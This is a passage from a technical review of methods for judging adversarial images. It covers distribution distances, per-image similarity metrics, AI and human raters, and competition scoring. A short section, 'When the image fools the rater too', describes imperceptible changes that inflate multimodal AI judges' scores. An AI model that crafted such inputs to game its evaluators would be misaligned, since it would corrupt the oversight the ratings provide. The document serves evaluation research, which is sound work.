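KID usually multiplies features in groups of up to three, so it is also sensitive to skewness. It still gives 0 for the set of values at −1 and +1, because that set and the normal distribution are both symmetric. Hao Chen's noise images had a KID of practically 0, as did the real photographs, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that their selection procedure made KID as misleading as FID.

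CMMD combines CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel, which can distinguish sets whose means, covariances and skewness match. *M3-Score* reports that CMMD also stays consistent under some distortions that make FID improve. But the evaluator has to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance, and Jia and colleagues warn that a poor choice greatly increases the number of images needed. Replacing the Fréchet distance may matter less than changing the features. Stein and colleagues found that kernel and Fréchet distances ranked the generators almost identically when both used the same network.

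Berthet and colleagues propose MIND, which projects the features of both sets onto a random direction, sorts each set's values and compares them in order, smallest with smallest and so on. It averages the squared differences over 100 to 1,000 directions. In the example with values at −1 and +1, MIND gives about 0.40 before scaling, while FID gives 0. With 5,000 images, MIND tracked the progress of an image generator's training about as well as FID did with 50,000. Even 5,000 images is more than most attack papers produce.

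Hao Chen's alternative, ZID, is a statistical test. It measures how similar the images are within the real set and within the generated set, using three definitions of similarity. For each definition, the sum of the two results mainly shows whether the sets lie in different places, and their difference mainly shows whether one is more spread out. ZID combines the three sums and three differences into a score. It then randomly reassigns the images to the two sets, usually 499 times, and counts how often the new score is at least as high as the original.

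The noise images with an FID of 24.7 had a ZID score of 17.2, higher than the scores for all 499 random reassignments. The real photographs scored 0.86, well within the range of chance. In tests with 200 items per set and eight kinds of artificial change, ZID detected each kind at least 70% of the time, while twelve established measures each missed at least one kind almost entirely. Hao Chen chose the strengths of these changes, so the detection rates don't show how ZID would perform on real attacks. Still, a method that works with 200 images would suit attacks with few successes.

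Random reassignment assumes that the two sets are independent, but an adversarial image made by editing a photograph is a near-copy of its original. An evaluator should therefore use separate photographs as the reference set. Like any significance test, ZID can also detect differences too small to matter if the sets are large enough.

### Separating realism from variety

FID is a single distance, so it does not show whether generated images look wrong or merely lack variety. Precision and recall measure the two separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside a ball around at least one real image in feature space, where each ball reaches to that image's k-th nearest real neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around generated images.

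The balls can be so large that badly damaged images still fall inside. Vashist and colleagues encoded 5,000 photographs with the compression network of Stable Diffusion, added random noise to the codes and turned them back into images. The damage was visible, but precision and recall both stayed at 1.00, even at the highest noise level. This is a problem when evaluating attacks such as LTA, which also alters these codes. If the reference set contains the original photographs, almost any edited image may fall inside its own original's ball. Precision also depends on the choice of k. For one generator, increasing k from 1 to 3 raised precision from 0.52 to 0.78 on the same images.

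Vashist and colleagues suggest using the distances themselves. Their Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i\|\varphi(y_j)-\varphi(x_i)\|_2,$$

where y_j is one of the m generated images and x_i is a real one. Chamfer-Coverage reverses the roles and averages the distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. In the experiment with damaged photographs, Chamfer-Fidelity rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0 as the noise increased. In the example with values at −1 and +1, fidelity would be close to 0, because real images with those values exist, while coverage would be about 0.54, because many real images have no close match.

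Chamfer distance uses a separate distance for each image, so an evaluator can sort the images and inspect the worst ones, which FID does not allow. For some tests, Vashist and colleagues searched only among real images of the same class. A husky image altered to look like a wolf would then probably be far from the real huskies, so this version might also help find images that no longer match their labels. But the distances are only as reliable as the features, and an attack that fools the feature extractor can put a good image of a husky far from the real ones. The evidence for Chamfer distance also comes mainly from artificial distortions and example pictures, and is weaker than a large rating study would provide.

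Jia and colleagues replace the features with a visual vocabulary of 4,096 codes. A network turns each picture into 128 codes from this vocabulary, and their Codebook Histogram Distance compares how often each code, and each pair of neighbouring codes, appears in the two sets of pictures. Because the network learned to reconstruct pictures, the codes retain texture details that a classifier may discard. The distance rose steadily as they added stronger noise to 1,000 images or shuffled blocks within them.

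### Tests on adversarial images

Most of these measures have had little testing on images made to fool a separate victim model:

| Measure | Closest test to adversarial images |
|---|---|
| Fréchet and kernel distances with DINOv2 | Six attacks in the SCOOTER study, with human ratings |
| R-FID | Pixel changes and noise images aimed at its own feature extractor |
| KID and ZID | Noise images fitted to FID's mean and covariance |
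| MIND | Artificial features with a matching mean and covariance |
| Precision, recall and Chamfer distance | Photographs with random noise in their Stable Diffusion codes |
| CMMD and Codebook Histogram Distance | Ordinary distortions such as noise |

The SCOOTER study, the only test with both real attacks and human ratings, had discouraging results. DINOv2 had matched human judgements well on ordinary generated images, but in SCOOTER its Fréchet distance favoured Natural Color Fool, whose images people rated least real. Sample size does not fully explain the mismatch, because the kernel distance also ranked Natural Color Fool ahead of DiffAttack and ACA.

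Researchers could run the other measures on equal-sized samples of SCOOTER's public images and compare the results with the rating gaps. Six attacks are too few to choose between measures that perform similarly, but they could show whether a measure ranks garish recolouring above barely visible edits.

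## Per-image similarity scores and AI raters as substitutes for people

FID describes a whole set of images, so it cannot replace people who judge images one at a time. Full-reference metrics and AI raters score single images, and both cost far less than a human study. A full-reference metric measures how close an altered image is to its original. An AI rater is a vision-language model that answers the same questions as a human participant.

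### Comparing an image with its original

Attack papers often report PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS or TOPIQ.

**PSNR**, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the mean squared difference (MSE) between the pixel values of the two images. For values from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}},$$

in decibels, and higher means closer. Moving every value by 8/255 gives a PSNR of about 30. So does moving one value in a hundred by 80/255, although a concentrated patch like that is much easier to see. PSNR can also drop sharply if the whole photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, which nobody would notice.

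**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares small matching windows x and x′ of the two images:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2)}.$$

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² its variance, σ_xx′ the covariance between the windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Blur, noise and displaced edges lower SSIM a lot, while an even change in brightness has less effect. Many programs compute SSIM on greyscale copies of the images, so a change of hue may barely affect the score.

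**LPIPS**, learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a neural network and compares their features φ at several layers l:

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat\varphi^l_{hw}(x)-\hat\varphi^l_{hw}(x'))\big\|_2^2.$$

The LPIPS formula averages over the H_l × W_l positions in each layer. Its developers fitted the weights w_l to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Identical images score 0. LPIPS responds to changes in texture and tolerates small shifts better than PSNR does.

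**TOPIQ** also compares network features, but it uses the features that represent whole objects to determine where fine detail matters most. Damage to a dog's face should therefore lower the score more than the same damage to the grass. Higher scores are better.

Chen and colleagues computed these metrics for their query attack and for several transfer attacks:

| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | TOPIQ |
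|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-SimBA (a version of the query attack) | 24.5 | 0.721 | 0.077 | 0.806 |
| DiffAttack | 22.5 | 0.664 | 0.143 | 0.613 |
| APA-GC | 21.1 | 0.667 | 0.220 | 0.481 |
| ACA | 18.0 | 0.565 | 0.386 | 0.352 |
| NatADiff | 9.1 | 0.179 | 0.738 | 0.240 |

Latent-SimBA has the best score in every column, but it is a weak attack. It lowered the victim models' average accuracy only from 89.4% to 79.6%, while ACA lowered it to 38.6%. An attack that returned every photograph unchanged would have a perfect score on all four metrics. As with FID, an evaluator should compute these metrics on successful images and report the success rate too.

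Scores from different papers are not comparable either. Huang and Tang report a PSNR of 27.5 for DiffAttack, better than the 22.5 in the table, but an LPIPS of 0.169, worse than the table's 0.143. The attack settings, the image size and the choice of network inside LPIPS could all contribute to these differences.

### Images made from scratch

NatADiff's scores in the table do not measure the quality of its images, because it generates each one from a class label and there is no original to compare it with. Chen and colleagues note that the metrics instead compare two different images of the same class. A PSNR of 9.1 means that pixel values typically differ by about 90 levels on the 256-level scale, but two unaltered photographs of different tigers would probably score about as badly. An evaluator should leave these cells empty.

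An evaluator can instead compare the adversarial image with an unattacked one from the same generator and prompt, as in the earlier label check. But the unattacked image may itself look fake.

NIQE and BRISQUE don't need the original image. They measure how far the statistics of a single picture deviate from those of natural images, and lower is better. NatADiff has a BRISQUE score of 18.1, close to the 17.6 of the clean photographs. However, one version of Chen and colleagues' attack scored 14.9, and another had a NIQE of 4.9 against 5.6 for the clean photographs. The attacks are unlikely to have made real photographs more natural. The diffusion model may have removed some camera noise or compression marks.

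### Fifteen metrics against human ratings

Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 full-reference metrics on the images from their six main SCOOTER experiments. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between each metric's scores and the images' average human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings put the images in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. They reversed the sign for metrics such as LPIPS, where lower is better.

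| Attack | Ratings per image (approx.) | TOPIQ | Best of the 15 | Worst of the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 8.8 | 0.459 | TOPIQ, 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.267 | TOPIQ, 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.135 | TOPIQ, 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |
| NCF | 1.7 | 0.127 | PSNR, 0.149 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.097 | TOPIQ, 0.097 | CW-SSIM, −0.156 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | −0.057 | PieAPP, 0.169 | VIF, −0.087 |

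TOPIQ was the most consistent metric, but its correlations were moderate at best and slightly negative for cAdv. No metric worked across all six attacks. SSIM did worst on SemanticAdv, which is unsurprising because that attack shifts hue and saturation, while SSIM mainly compares patterns of brightness.

Some of these correlations are low because the human ratings are noisy. Suppose real differences between images account for a fifth of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest comes from differences between people and from chance. With 1.7 ratings per image, as for NCF, even a perfect metric would have a correlation of only about 0.54. People also rated nearly all NCF and cAdv images near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation to predict.

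Neither explanation applies to AdvPP, whose images had about ten ratings each and an average rating much nearer the middle of the scale. With that many ratings, a perfect metric would reach about 0.85 under the same assumption, but the best of 15 metrics reached 0.097, which is indistinguishable from zero with 241 images. This failure matters because AdvPP is the most convincing of the six attacks, and evaluators most need a metric that works on convincing images.

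Fazlija and colleagues still consider per-image metrics more promising than distances between sets, partly because TOPIQ's ranking of the attacks is closer to the human one. It is closer than the Fréchet distance's ranking, but not closer than the kernel distance's. If we rank the attacks by the gap between people's ratings of real and adversarial images, this human ranking has a correlation of about 0.09 with TOPIQ's, 0.20 with the kernel distance's and −0.94 with the Fréchet distance's. TOPIQ puts ACA last, at 0.278, although ACA had the second-smallest gap in people's ratings. ACA redraws the whole picture, so its images can look fairly convincing without resembling their originals.

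### What a low LPIPS leaves open

Huang and Tang write that their attack's low LPIPS "confirms better alignment with human perception". LPIPS imitates human judgements only about which of two images is closer to a third. Someone who sees an adversarial image has no original to compare it with, and can only judge whether the picture looks right. Huang and Tang's attack also copies the most important regions of a photograph into the new image, so the method itself makes the two images somewhat similar.

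An image can have a low LPIPS and still look wrong. The metric averages over the whole picture, so a garbled word on a shop sign adds little to the score, even though it may be the first thing a viewer notices. A mirror image of a landscape could have a high LPIPS and look entirely real.

A low LPIPS is also poor evidence that the original label is still correct. The visible differences between a husky and a timber wolf are small compared with a change of background. An attack that altered only the eyes and muzzle could turn the husky into a wolf while keeping LPIPS low, whereas replacing the snow with grass would raise LPIPS more without changing the correct label.

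LPIPS is even less useful when the attack has optimised it. Such an attack searches for an image that fools the victim with the lowest possible LPIPS. A candidate can score well either because it is close to the original or because the network inside LPIPS is insensitive to a visible flaw, and the search does not distinguish between these cases. The final score will therefore tend to be too good, which gives the attack an unfair advantage over those that did not optimise LPIPS. As with FID, a fair comparison needs human ratings or a metric built on a network that was not used to make the images.

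### GPT-4o as a rater

Fazlija and colleagues also gave their images to GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024. They turned the instructions for human participants into a prompt and asked the model to rate one image at a time on the same scale from −2 to +2.

It gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating, with an average of 1.81. The results for the adversarial images were less even:

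| Attack | Share GPT-4o rated as modified | GPT-4o's average | People's average | GPT-4o's gap | People's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | −1.69 | 3.31 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | −1.67 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| SemanticAdv | 89.1% | −0.91 | −1.06 | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | −1.39 | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | −1.16 | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | +0.50 | −0.52 | 1.31 | 1.11 |

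GPT-4o failed to identify most of AdvPP's images as modified and on average rated them as probably real, while people on average leaned towards "modified". Someone who relied on GPT-4o's average rating would conclude that AdvPP works.

GPT-4o rated real photographs much higher than people did, so even AdvPP's images scored 1.31 points below the photographs, more than six times the 0.2 margin that Fazlija and colleagues allow. When the attacks are ranked by this gap, GPT-4o's ranking is also close to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Evaluators who use an AI rater should therefore always have it rate real photographs too and compare the averages.

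At June 2025 prices, rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o cost about $4.90, while a human study of one attack cost about $293 (£215). GPT-4o is therefore useful as a first screen. A developer could test ten settings of an attack for $49 and discard those that GPT-4o easily detects, since people would probably detect them too. The remaining settings would still need a human study because, as AdvPP shows, a good rating from GPT-4o is not evidence that people would be fooled.

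### Newer models

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones are better at some of these tasks. None of the following studies used adversarial images, so their results apply only partly to such images.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 23 models could tell real photographs from realistic AI-generated pictures. Gemini 3 Pro was right 84% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 82%, compared with 68% for the best of five human experts. GPT-5.2 scored only 64%.

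These figures measure how well a model detects AI-generated images, not how well it agrees with people. A rater that finds traces no person can see would be a good detector but a poor substitute for human participants, because it would reject attacks that people find convincing. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake with AdvPP. Predicting human ratings requires a model whose errors resemble people's.

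Accuracy also varies with the source of the images. *Beyond Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 correctly identified 78.8% of AI-generated faces, well above its result in Zhao and colleagues' test. But the six models in that study together detected only 50.4% of the faces made by Gemini 3. For video, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 recognised more than 99% of real clips and less than 5% of generated ones. It labelled almost every clip as real, so its score on real clips is little evidence that it can tell them from generated ones.

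Studies that directly compare AI raters with people give mixed results. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the rank correlation between AI and human ratings of generated images was between 0.57 and 0.70, about as high as the correlation between two people's ratings. Agreement was weaker on visual flaws, because the model rated images with unreadable text or glitches at the edges of objects too highly. AI raters may therefore miss flaws in adversarial images, since DiffAttack damages writing and AdvPP deforms backgrounds.

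AI raters may also be poor at recognising when two images are equally good. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three AI models judged which of two pictures expressed a value more strongly. Most people answered "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, but most of the models did so for only five. The models agreed with one another more than the people did (Cohen's kappa 0.55 against 0.30), yet the models' majority vote hardly agreed with the human majority (0.15). Agreement among models therefore does not prove that people would answer the same way. The task was quite different from spotting an edit, but an equivalence test also depends on raters who can recognise when two images do not differ.

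### AI raters and label preservation

Newer models look more promising for checking labels. When Zhao and colleagues asked about the main objects in generated pictures, Gemini 3 Pro was right 94% of the time and the best human expert 86%. But the models' accuracy was about ten points lower on pictures that didn't match their prompts, and about 89% of their wrong answers described the intended content, even though they hadn't been given the prompts.

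This tendency could hide the fact that an image doesn't match its intended label. If an attacker asks for a husky and the diffusion model generates something closer to a wolf, an AI rater may still answer "husky". Zhao and colleagues caution that the mismatched pictures may also have been harder in other ways.

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a jury. The jury assessed photographs from car-mounted cameras to which editing programs had added fog, rain, snow or darkness. Each model compared an edited picture with its original and accepted it only if the weather looked convincing and the scene had otherwise stayed the same.

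The models applied very different standards. Claude accepted 76% of the edited pictures and Gemini only 44%, although Gemini accepted the most real bad-weather photographs (99%). The ranking of the editing methods stayed the same whichever models were on the jury, so Ruck and colleagues recommend using the scores only to rank methods. They did not compare the jury's judgements with people's.

Their single verdict also mixes whether the image looks realistic with whether it preserves the scene. Across all methods, 80% of rejections were only for unrealistic appearance, but for OpenAI's editing model, 74% were only for changes to the scene. An evaluator of adversarial images should ask about the label and the realism separately, and not show the original when asking about realism. If a question requires comparing two images, the evaluator can ask it with the images in both orders and combine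 the answers, as *VLIC* (2025) does, so that a preference for whichever image comes first cancels out.

### When the image fools the rater too

An AI rater is itself an image model, so an adversarial image may mislead both the victim model and the rater. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) shows that changes too small for people to notice can raise the scores such models give. An attacker who optimises against the rater, or keeps only the images it scores highly, can make its ratings worthless.

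It is less clear that ordinary attacks have this effect by accident. If they did, GPT-4o should have most often missed the images that also fool other models. ACA fits that pattern, since its images cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 98.9% to 26.6%. But DiffAttack's images cut it to 52.6%, and GPT-4o still flagged 89% of them. AdvPP's images only cut it to 85.5%, yet GPT-4o missed most of them, more likely because AdvPP's edits are subtle. The risk is probably greater when the rater has to name the object, because the attack was designed to disrupt that task.

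The remedy in either case is to have people rate a random subset S of the images and use their answers to correct the model's. If ā is the model's average rating and h̄ is people's, the corrected estimate for all the images is

$$\hat h = \bar a_{\text{all}} + (\bar h_S - \bar a_S).$$

The evaluator has to calculate this correction separately for each attack, because the model's error varies. In the SCOOTER data, the correction would be −0.16 points for SemanticAdv, +0.12 for DiffAttack and −1.02 for AdvPP. Applying SemanticAdv's correction to AdvPP would give an estimate of +0.34, whereas people's average rating was −0.52.

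Calibration removes the model's average error, but it saves human effort only if the model's ratings correlate with people's across images. If that correlation is r and people rate only a small part of the whole set, optimally weighting the model's ratings reduces the number of images that people must rate by a fraction of about r², which is only a quarter when r is 0.5.

Ratings of real photographs need a separate correction. GPT-4o rated each image in isolation, so its average for real photographs was 1.81 regardless of the attack being assessed. People rated real photographs lower on average in the experiments with more convincing attacks, so the human-rated subset should mix real and adversarial images as a full study would.

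## Combining the measures into one verdict

An evaluator with success rates, human labels, ratings and automatic distances for several attacks may still have to say which attack is best. Chen, Mao and colleagues had to do this for about a hundred teams when they organised a 2021 competition. They scored the entries with a formula in the early stages and with human judges at the end (*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, 2021).

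Teams received ImageNet photographs that the target models classified correctly, and had to alter them so that the models misclassified them. The teams had no access to the models, so every entry was a transfer attack. Each of the three stages used a different set of 5,000 photographs.

### The machine score

In the first two stages, the organisers calculated

$$S = 100\times\text{ASR}\times\sqrt{1-\frac{\min(\text{FID},200)}{200}}\times\sqrt{1-2(L-0.2)},$$

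where FID compares the altered images with the clean ones. L is the LPIPS distance, which the organisers raised to 0.2 if it was lower and cut to 0.7 if it was higher. With an ASR of 0.80, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.30, the three factors are 0.80, 0.87 and 0.89, and the score is 62. If FID rises to 100, the score falls to 51. A team could make up that loss by raising its ASR to 0.98, so the formula treats 50 points of FID as worth 18 percentage points of success.

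The formula treats any LPIPS below 0.2 as exactly 0.2, so images with visible changes can still receive full marks on this factor. DiffAttack would have done so with its LPIPS of 0.143 in the 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues, although participants in the SCOOTER study easily recognised its images as modified. The organisers included LPIPS only to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures from the internet that happen to fool image models, and a lenient limit is enough for that.

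A team could also raise its score by leaving the most difficult photographs unaltered. The printed formula for FID covers every submitted image, so this could improve the team's FID, and it would not lower its ASR if those attacks were going to fail anyway.

The formula also influenced which attacks people built. The team Advers tried several kinds of attack in the first stage and settled on pixel noise because it got a higher machine score. Another team, DemiguiseWoo, included LPIPS in its attack's objective. The competition therefore attracted a good deal of ordinary pixel noise, even though it was about unrestricted attacks. The winning entry was also a pixel attack, which chose a separate limit for each photograph.

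### The human score

In the final stage, the organisers ran each team's attack on new photographs and showed judges only the images that had fooled the model. Five people saw each altered image beside its original. They voted on whether the meaning had changed, and graded the image quality on five levels. The score was

$$\sum_{x':\,f(x')\neq y} S_s(x')\times\frac{S_q(x')}{5},$$

where S_s is 1 if the majority thought the meaning was unchanged and 0 otherwise, and S_q is the average quality grade. A perfect attack would have scored 5,000.

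This formula gives more points for higher grades, but the printed scale defines level 1 as the highest quality and level 5 as an image in which people can barely identify the object. Liu and colleagues, whose team, AdvRandom, won, describe the grade as a reward from 1 to 5, so the organisers presumably reversed the scale before scoring.

Judges graded each image with the original in front of them, and several of the levels concern how easily they could recognise the object. The grades therefore do not measure whether an image looks real, and a convincing image that differed from its original could have received a poor grade. An image with the lowest grade still received a fifth of a point if it kept its meaning, so five such images, though barely recognisable, counted as much as one perfect image.

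### Why GoodAdv came second

The judges and the formula both put AdvRandom first among the five best teams, but they disagreed about GoodAdv, which altered mainly the fine detail in its images. Dividing each machine score by the ASR leaves the product of the FID and LPIPS factors, which the table lists as the visual factor:

| Team | Stage II ASR | Stage II machine score | Visual factor | Final human score |
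|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.8% | 74.9 | 0.91 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.0% | 57.3 | 0.75 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 63.3 | 0.83 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 66.3 | 0.83 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 0.70 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv had the second-lowest visual factor and the lowest ASR of the five, yet the judges ranked it second. The organisers attribute this to the good visual quality of most of its images. That would mean the formula's rating of those images was badly wrong, but the final scores suggest a different explanation.

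With 5,000 photographs and grades divided by five, the average grade per successful image is

$$\text{quality}=\frac{\text{human score}}{1{,}000\times\text{ASR}}.$$

AdvRandom reports a quality score of 2.85 for its own images and 2.3 for the runner-up's. If the runner-up is GoodAdv, its final ASR was 2,114/2,300, or about 0.92, compared with 0.78 for the winner. GoodAdv would then have placed second because it fooled the model unusually often, even though the judges graded its images well below the winner's.

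"Runner-up" could also mean the team with the second-best quality. The team fangzheng00 reports a final ASR of 78.4%, which also gives a quality of 2.3. But on that reading, GoodAdv's quality was at most 2.3 and its ASR was at least 0.92. The organisers' explanation is doubtful either way.

Even this average does not show how good the images looked, because images that changed meaning count as zero. The winner's 2.85 could mean that every image kept its meaning and the average grade was 2.85, or that 71% kept their meaning and those images averaged 4. Reporting the share of images that kept their meaning separately from their average grade would have shown which was true.

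The results are also weak evidence about how well the formula predicts human judgement. The photographs changed at every stage, the organisers replaced the target models after the first stage, and teams could revise their attacks during the competition. Advers had an ASR of 80.0% in stage II and 95.5% in the final. GoodAdv's visual factor of 0.75 may therefore come from quite different images from those the judges saw.

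Members of GoodAdv later reported the measures separately. Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021), in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, kept the competition's rescaled FID but did not multiply it by the success rate. Against the network Inception-ResNet-v2, their attack had a success rate of 91.0% and a rescaled FID of 99.96%, while the pixel attack PGD had 96.0% and 97.8%. Multiplying the two would put PGD ahead and hide that each attack is better on one measure. The rescaling also makes the difference in FID look tiny, although the scores correspond to original FIDs of about 0.2 and 8.6.

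### Success rates and human ratings in SCOOTER

SCOOTER provides a cleaner comparison, because participants rated images that had fooled the same victim model. The table sets each attack's success rate and rating gap beside the results from the four standard classifiers on which Fazlija and colleagues also tested the images:

| Attack | ASR on the victim | Rating gap | Fooled none of the four | Fooled all four | Correlation of rating with number fooled |
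|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | 2.72 | 60.7% | 3.9% | −0.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 2.39 | 42.4% | 17.2% | −0.16 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 1.87 | 17.0% | 52.9% | −0.07 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 2.59 | 63.9% | 5.2% | 0.08 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 1.98 | 92.4% | 1.4% | 0.06 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 1.11 | 75.9% | 2.5% | −0.06 |

NCF fooled the victim most often but had the least convincing images, and the reverse was true of AdvPP. The data don't establish that attackers must choose between success and realism, or that success rate and imperceptibility are uncorrelated, as Fazlija and colleagues conclude.

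Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between ASR and the rating gap is 0.71, so the more successful attacks tended to look worse. A random order would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The correlation rises to 0.82 when the seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, is included, because it had the lowest ASR (3.6%) and the smallest gap (1.01). But GA-DMI-FSA had no access to the victim model, so its low success rate is partly due to a harder task.

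The main problem is that the study tested each attack at only one setting. Testing more attacks would help, but it wouldn't fix this. A weaker version of NCF might fool the model 8% of the time with barely noticeable colour changes. The attacks also had different numbers of tries and succeeded on different photographs. Researchers could show a real trade-off by varying the strength of a single attack on a fixed set of photographs, and then finding the same pattern for many attacks.

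Fazlija and colleagues infer from the near-zero correlations in the last column that fooling several models and fooling people are largely separate goals. That conclusion may be slightly too strong. DiffAttack's correlation has a 95% confidence interval of −0.21 to −0.10, so images that fooled more models tended to look a little worse. Each DiffAttack image had only about two ratings, and correcting for this noise, under the assumption used earlier for full-reference metrics, gives a correlation of about −0.27. A correlation would be hard to detect for SemanticAdv because 92% of its images fooled none of the four classifiers. Even so, evaluators clearly can't substitute transfer for human ratings. ACA transferred far better than any other attack, but its images were neither the most nor the least convincing.

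### Counting images that pass every test

A more direct way to combine the measures is to count the images that pass all of them. Suppose two attacks each alter the same 1,000 photographs:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fool the model | 700 | 400 |
| Of these, images that keep their label | 630 (90%) | 392 (98%) |
| Of these, images that look real | 252 (40%) | 333 (85%) |

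Attack A has the higher ASR and more verified successes, but Attack B produces more images that also look real. An illegal streamer whose viewers only need to recognise the picture would choose A, while someone who has to avoid suspicion would choose B. Publishing all three rows lets readers decide which count matters for the threat they have in mind.

Checking labels can change a result considerably, even for pixel attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a test in which a leading hardened network classified 7,371 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. People then looked at the 2,629 images it got wrong. An image counted as valid if two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 1,902 passed. People could not reliably label the other 28% either, and removing those lowers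 the network's error rate from 26.3% to 20.5%. Some of these tiny images may have been hard to recognise even before the attack.

Label checks also have to allow for images that show more than one thing. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) add a secondary object to the background of a picture so that the attack can alter something besides the main subject. In one version, the added object belongs to the target class. If a picture of a dog has a teapot added to the background and the classifier outputs "teapot", people will still say that the main subject is a dog, but the classifier is not plainly wrong. An evaluator should therefore also check whether the target class is visible. The 2021 competition's rules required altered images to have a single meaning, which would probably exclude such a picture.

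"Looks real" also needs a rule that applies to single images, such as a majority of five people calling the image real when shown it alone. Real photographs again provide the baseline, so if only 88% of them passed, Attack B's 85% would be close to the best possible result. When each image has too few ratings for a majority vote, as in SCOOTER, the evaluator can count verified successes and test the realism of the whole group separately.

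### Measuring every rate on the same images

The counts in the table come from multiplying conditional rates:

$$P(\text{all three}) = P(\text{fools})\times P(\text{keeps label}\mid\text{fools})\times P(\text{looks real}\mid\text{fools, keeps label}).$$

Each rate applies only to the images that passed the earlier tests, so an evaluator can't multiply rates measured on other sets. Suppose 700 of 1,000 images fool the model and 700 look real. Multiplying 70% by 70% gives 490 images that do both, but the true number could be anywhere from 400 to 700. It is probably below 490 if the larger changes are the ones that fool the model.

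Averaging over several models creates a similar problem. The 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues averages the image quality of each transfer attack over nine surrogates, and that of their own query attack over eleven victims. These averages are reasonable for describing quality, but readers can't combine them with average success rates to find how often images both succeed and look real. For example, images made on one surrogate might succeed 90% of the time and look real 20% of the time, while those made on another succeed 10% and look real 80% of the time. Both averages are 50%, and multiplying them gives a joint rate of 25%. But even if success and realism are independent within each set, the actual joint rate is the average of 18% and 8%, or 13%.

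Automatic checks can also silently drop the worst images. Jiang and colleagues use a program to outline the main subject before and after the attack, then measure how much the outlines overlap. If such a program can't find the subject in a badly damaged image, there is no second outline to compare. An evaluator who averages only the remaining pairs will overstate how well the attack preserves its subjects. The evaluator should count these failures against the attack, or at least report them.

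People can judge a sample of the images, but a small sample makes the joint count uncertain. If they judge all the successful images, Attack B's lead of about 8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points. If they judge only 100 random successes from each attack, the margin rises to almost 8 points, nearly as large as the lead. These margins treat the attacks as separate samples. When both attacks use the same photographs, the evaluator can instead resample the photographs many times and recalculate the difference each time.

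### Products, thresholds and curves

The competition multiplied arbitrary scores, so its result can't be read as a count of images, as a product of conditional rates can. The ranking can also depend on how the evaluator rescales each score. Suppose one attack has an ASR of 0.80 and an FID of 90, another has 0.60 and 20, and both have an LPIPS below 0.2. The competition's formula gives the first attack 59 points and the second 57. Without the square roots, the scores would be 44 and 54, reversing the order. There is no obvious reason to prefer either version.

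Liu and colleagues use a clearer product, the success rate multiplied by the average reward for successful images. The reward is 1/ε, where ε is the size of the permitted change, so an attack that succeeds 40% of the time scores the same as one that needs twice the change to succeed 80% of the time. Adapting ε to each photograph raised the total score of their unrestricted attack from 28.8% to 31.3% but lowered the average reward from 0.562 to 0.536. The score rose because the attack succeeded often enough to outweigh the larger changes, but a reader couldn't tell this from the total alone.

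Adding up ranks avoids rescaling but has other problems. Fazlija and colleagues ranked the attacks on each of eight automatic measures and gave each attack 0 to 5 points per measure according to its rank. NCF came first with 31 of a possible 40 points, and ACA came last with 11, although people found ACA's images much more convincing than NCF's. Combining several measures cancels their errors only if the errors differ. For example, NCF got the highest score on coverage, the share of real images with a generated image nearby. Coverage tends to rise with the number of generated images, and NCF had by far the most.

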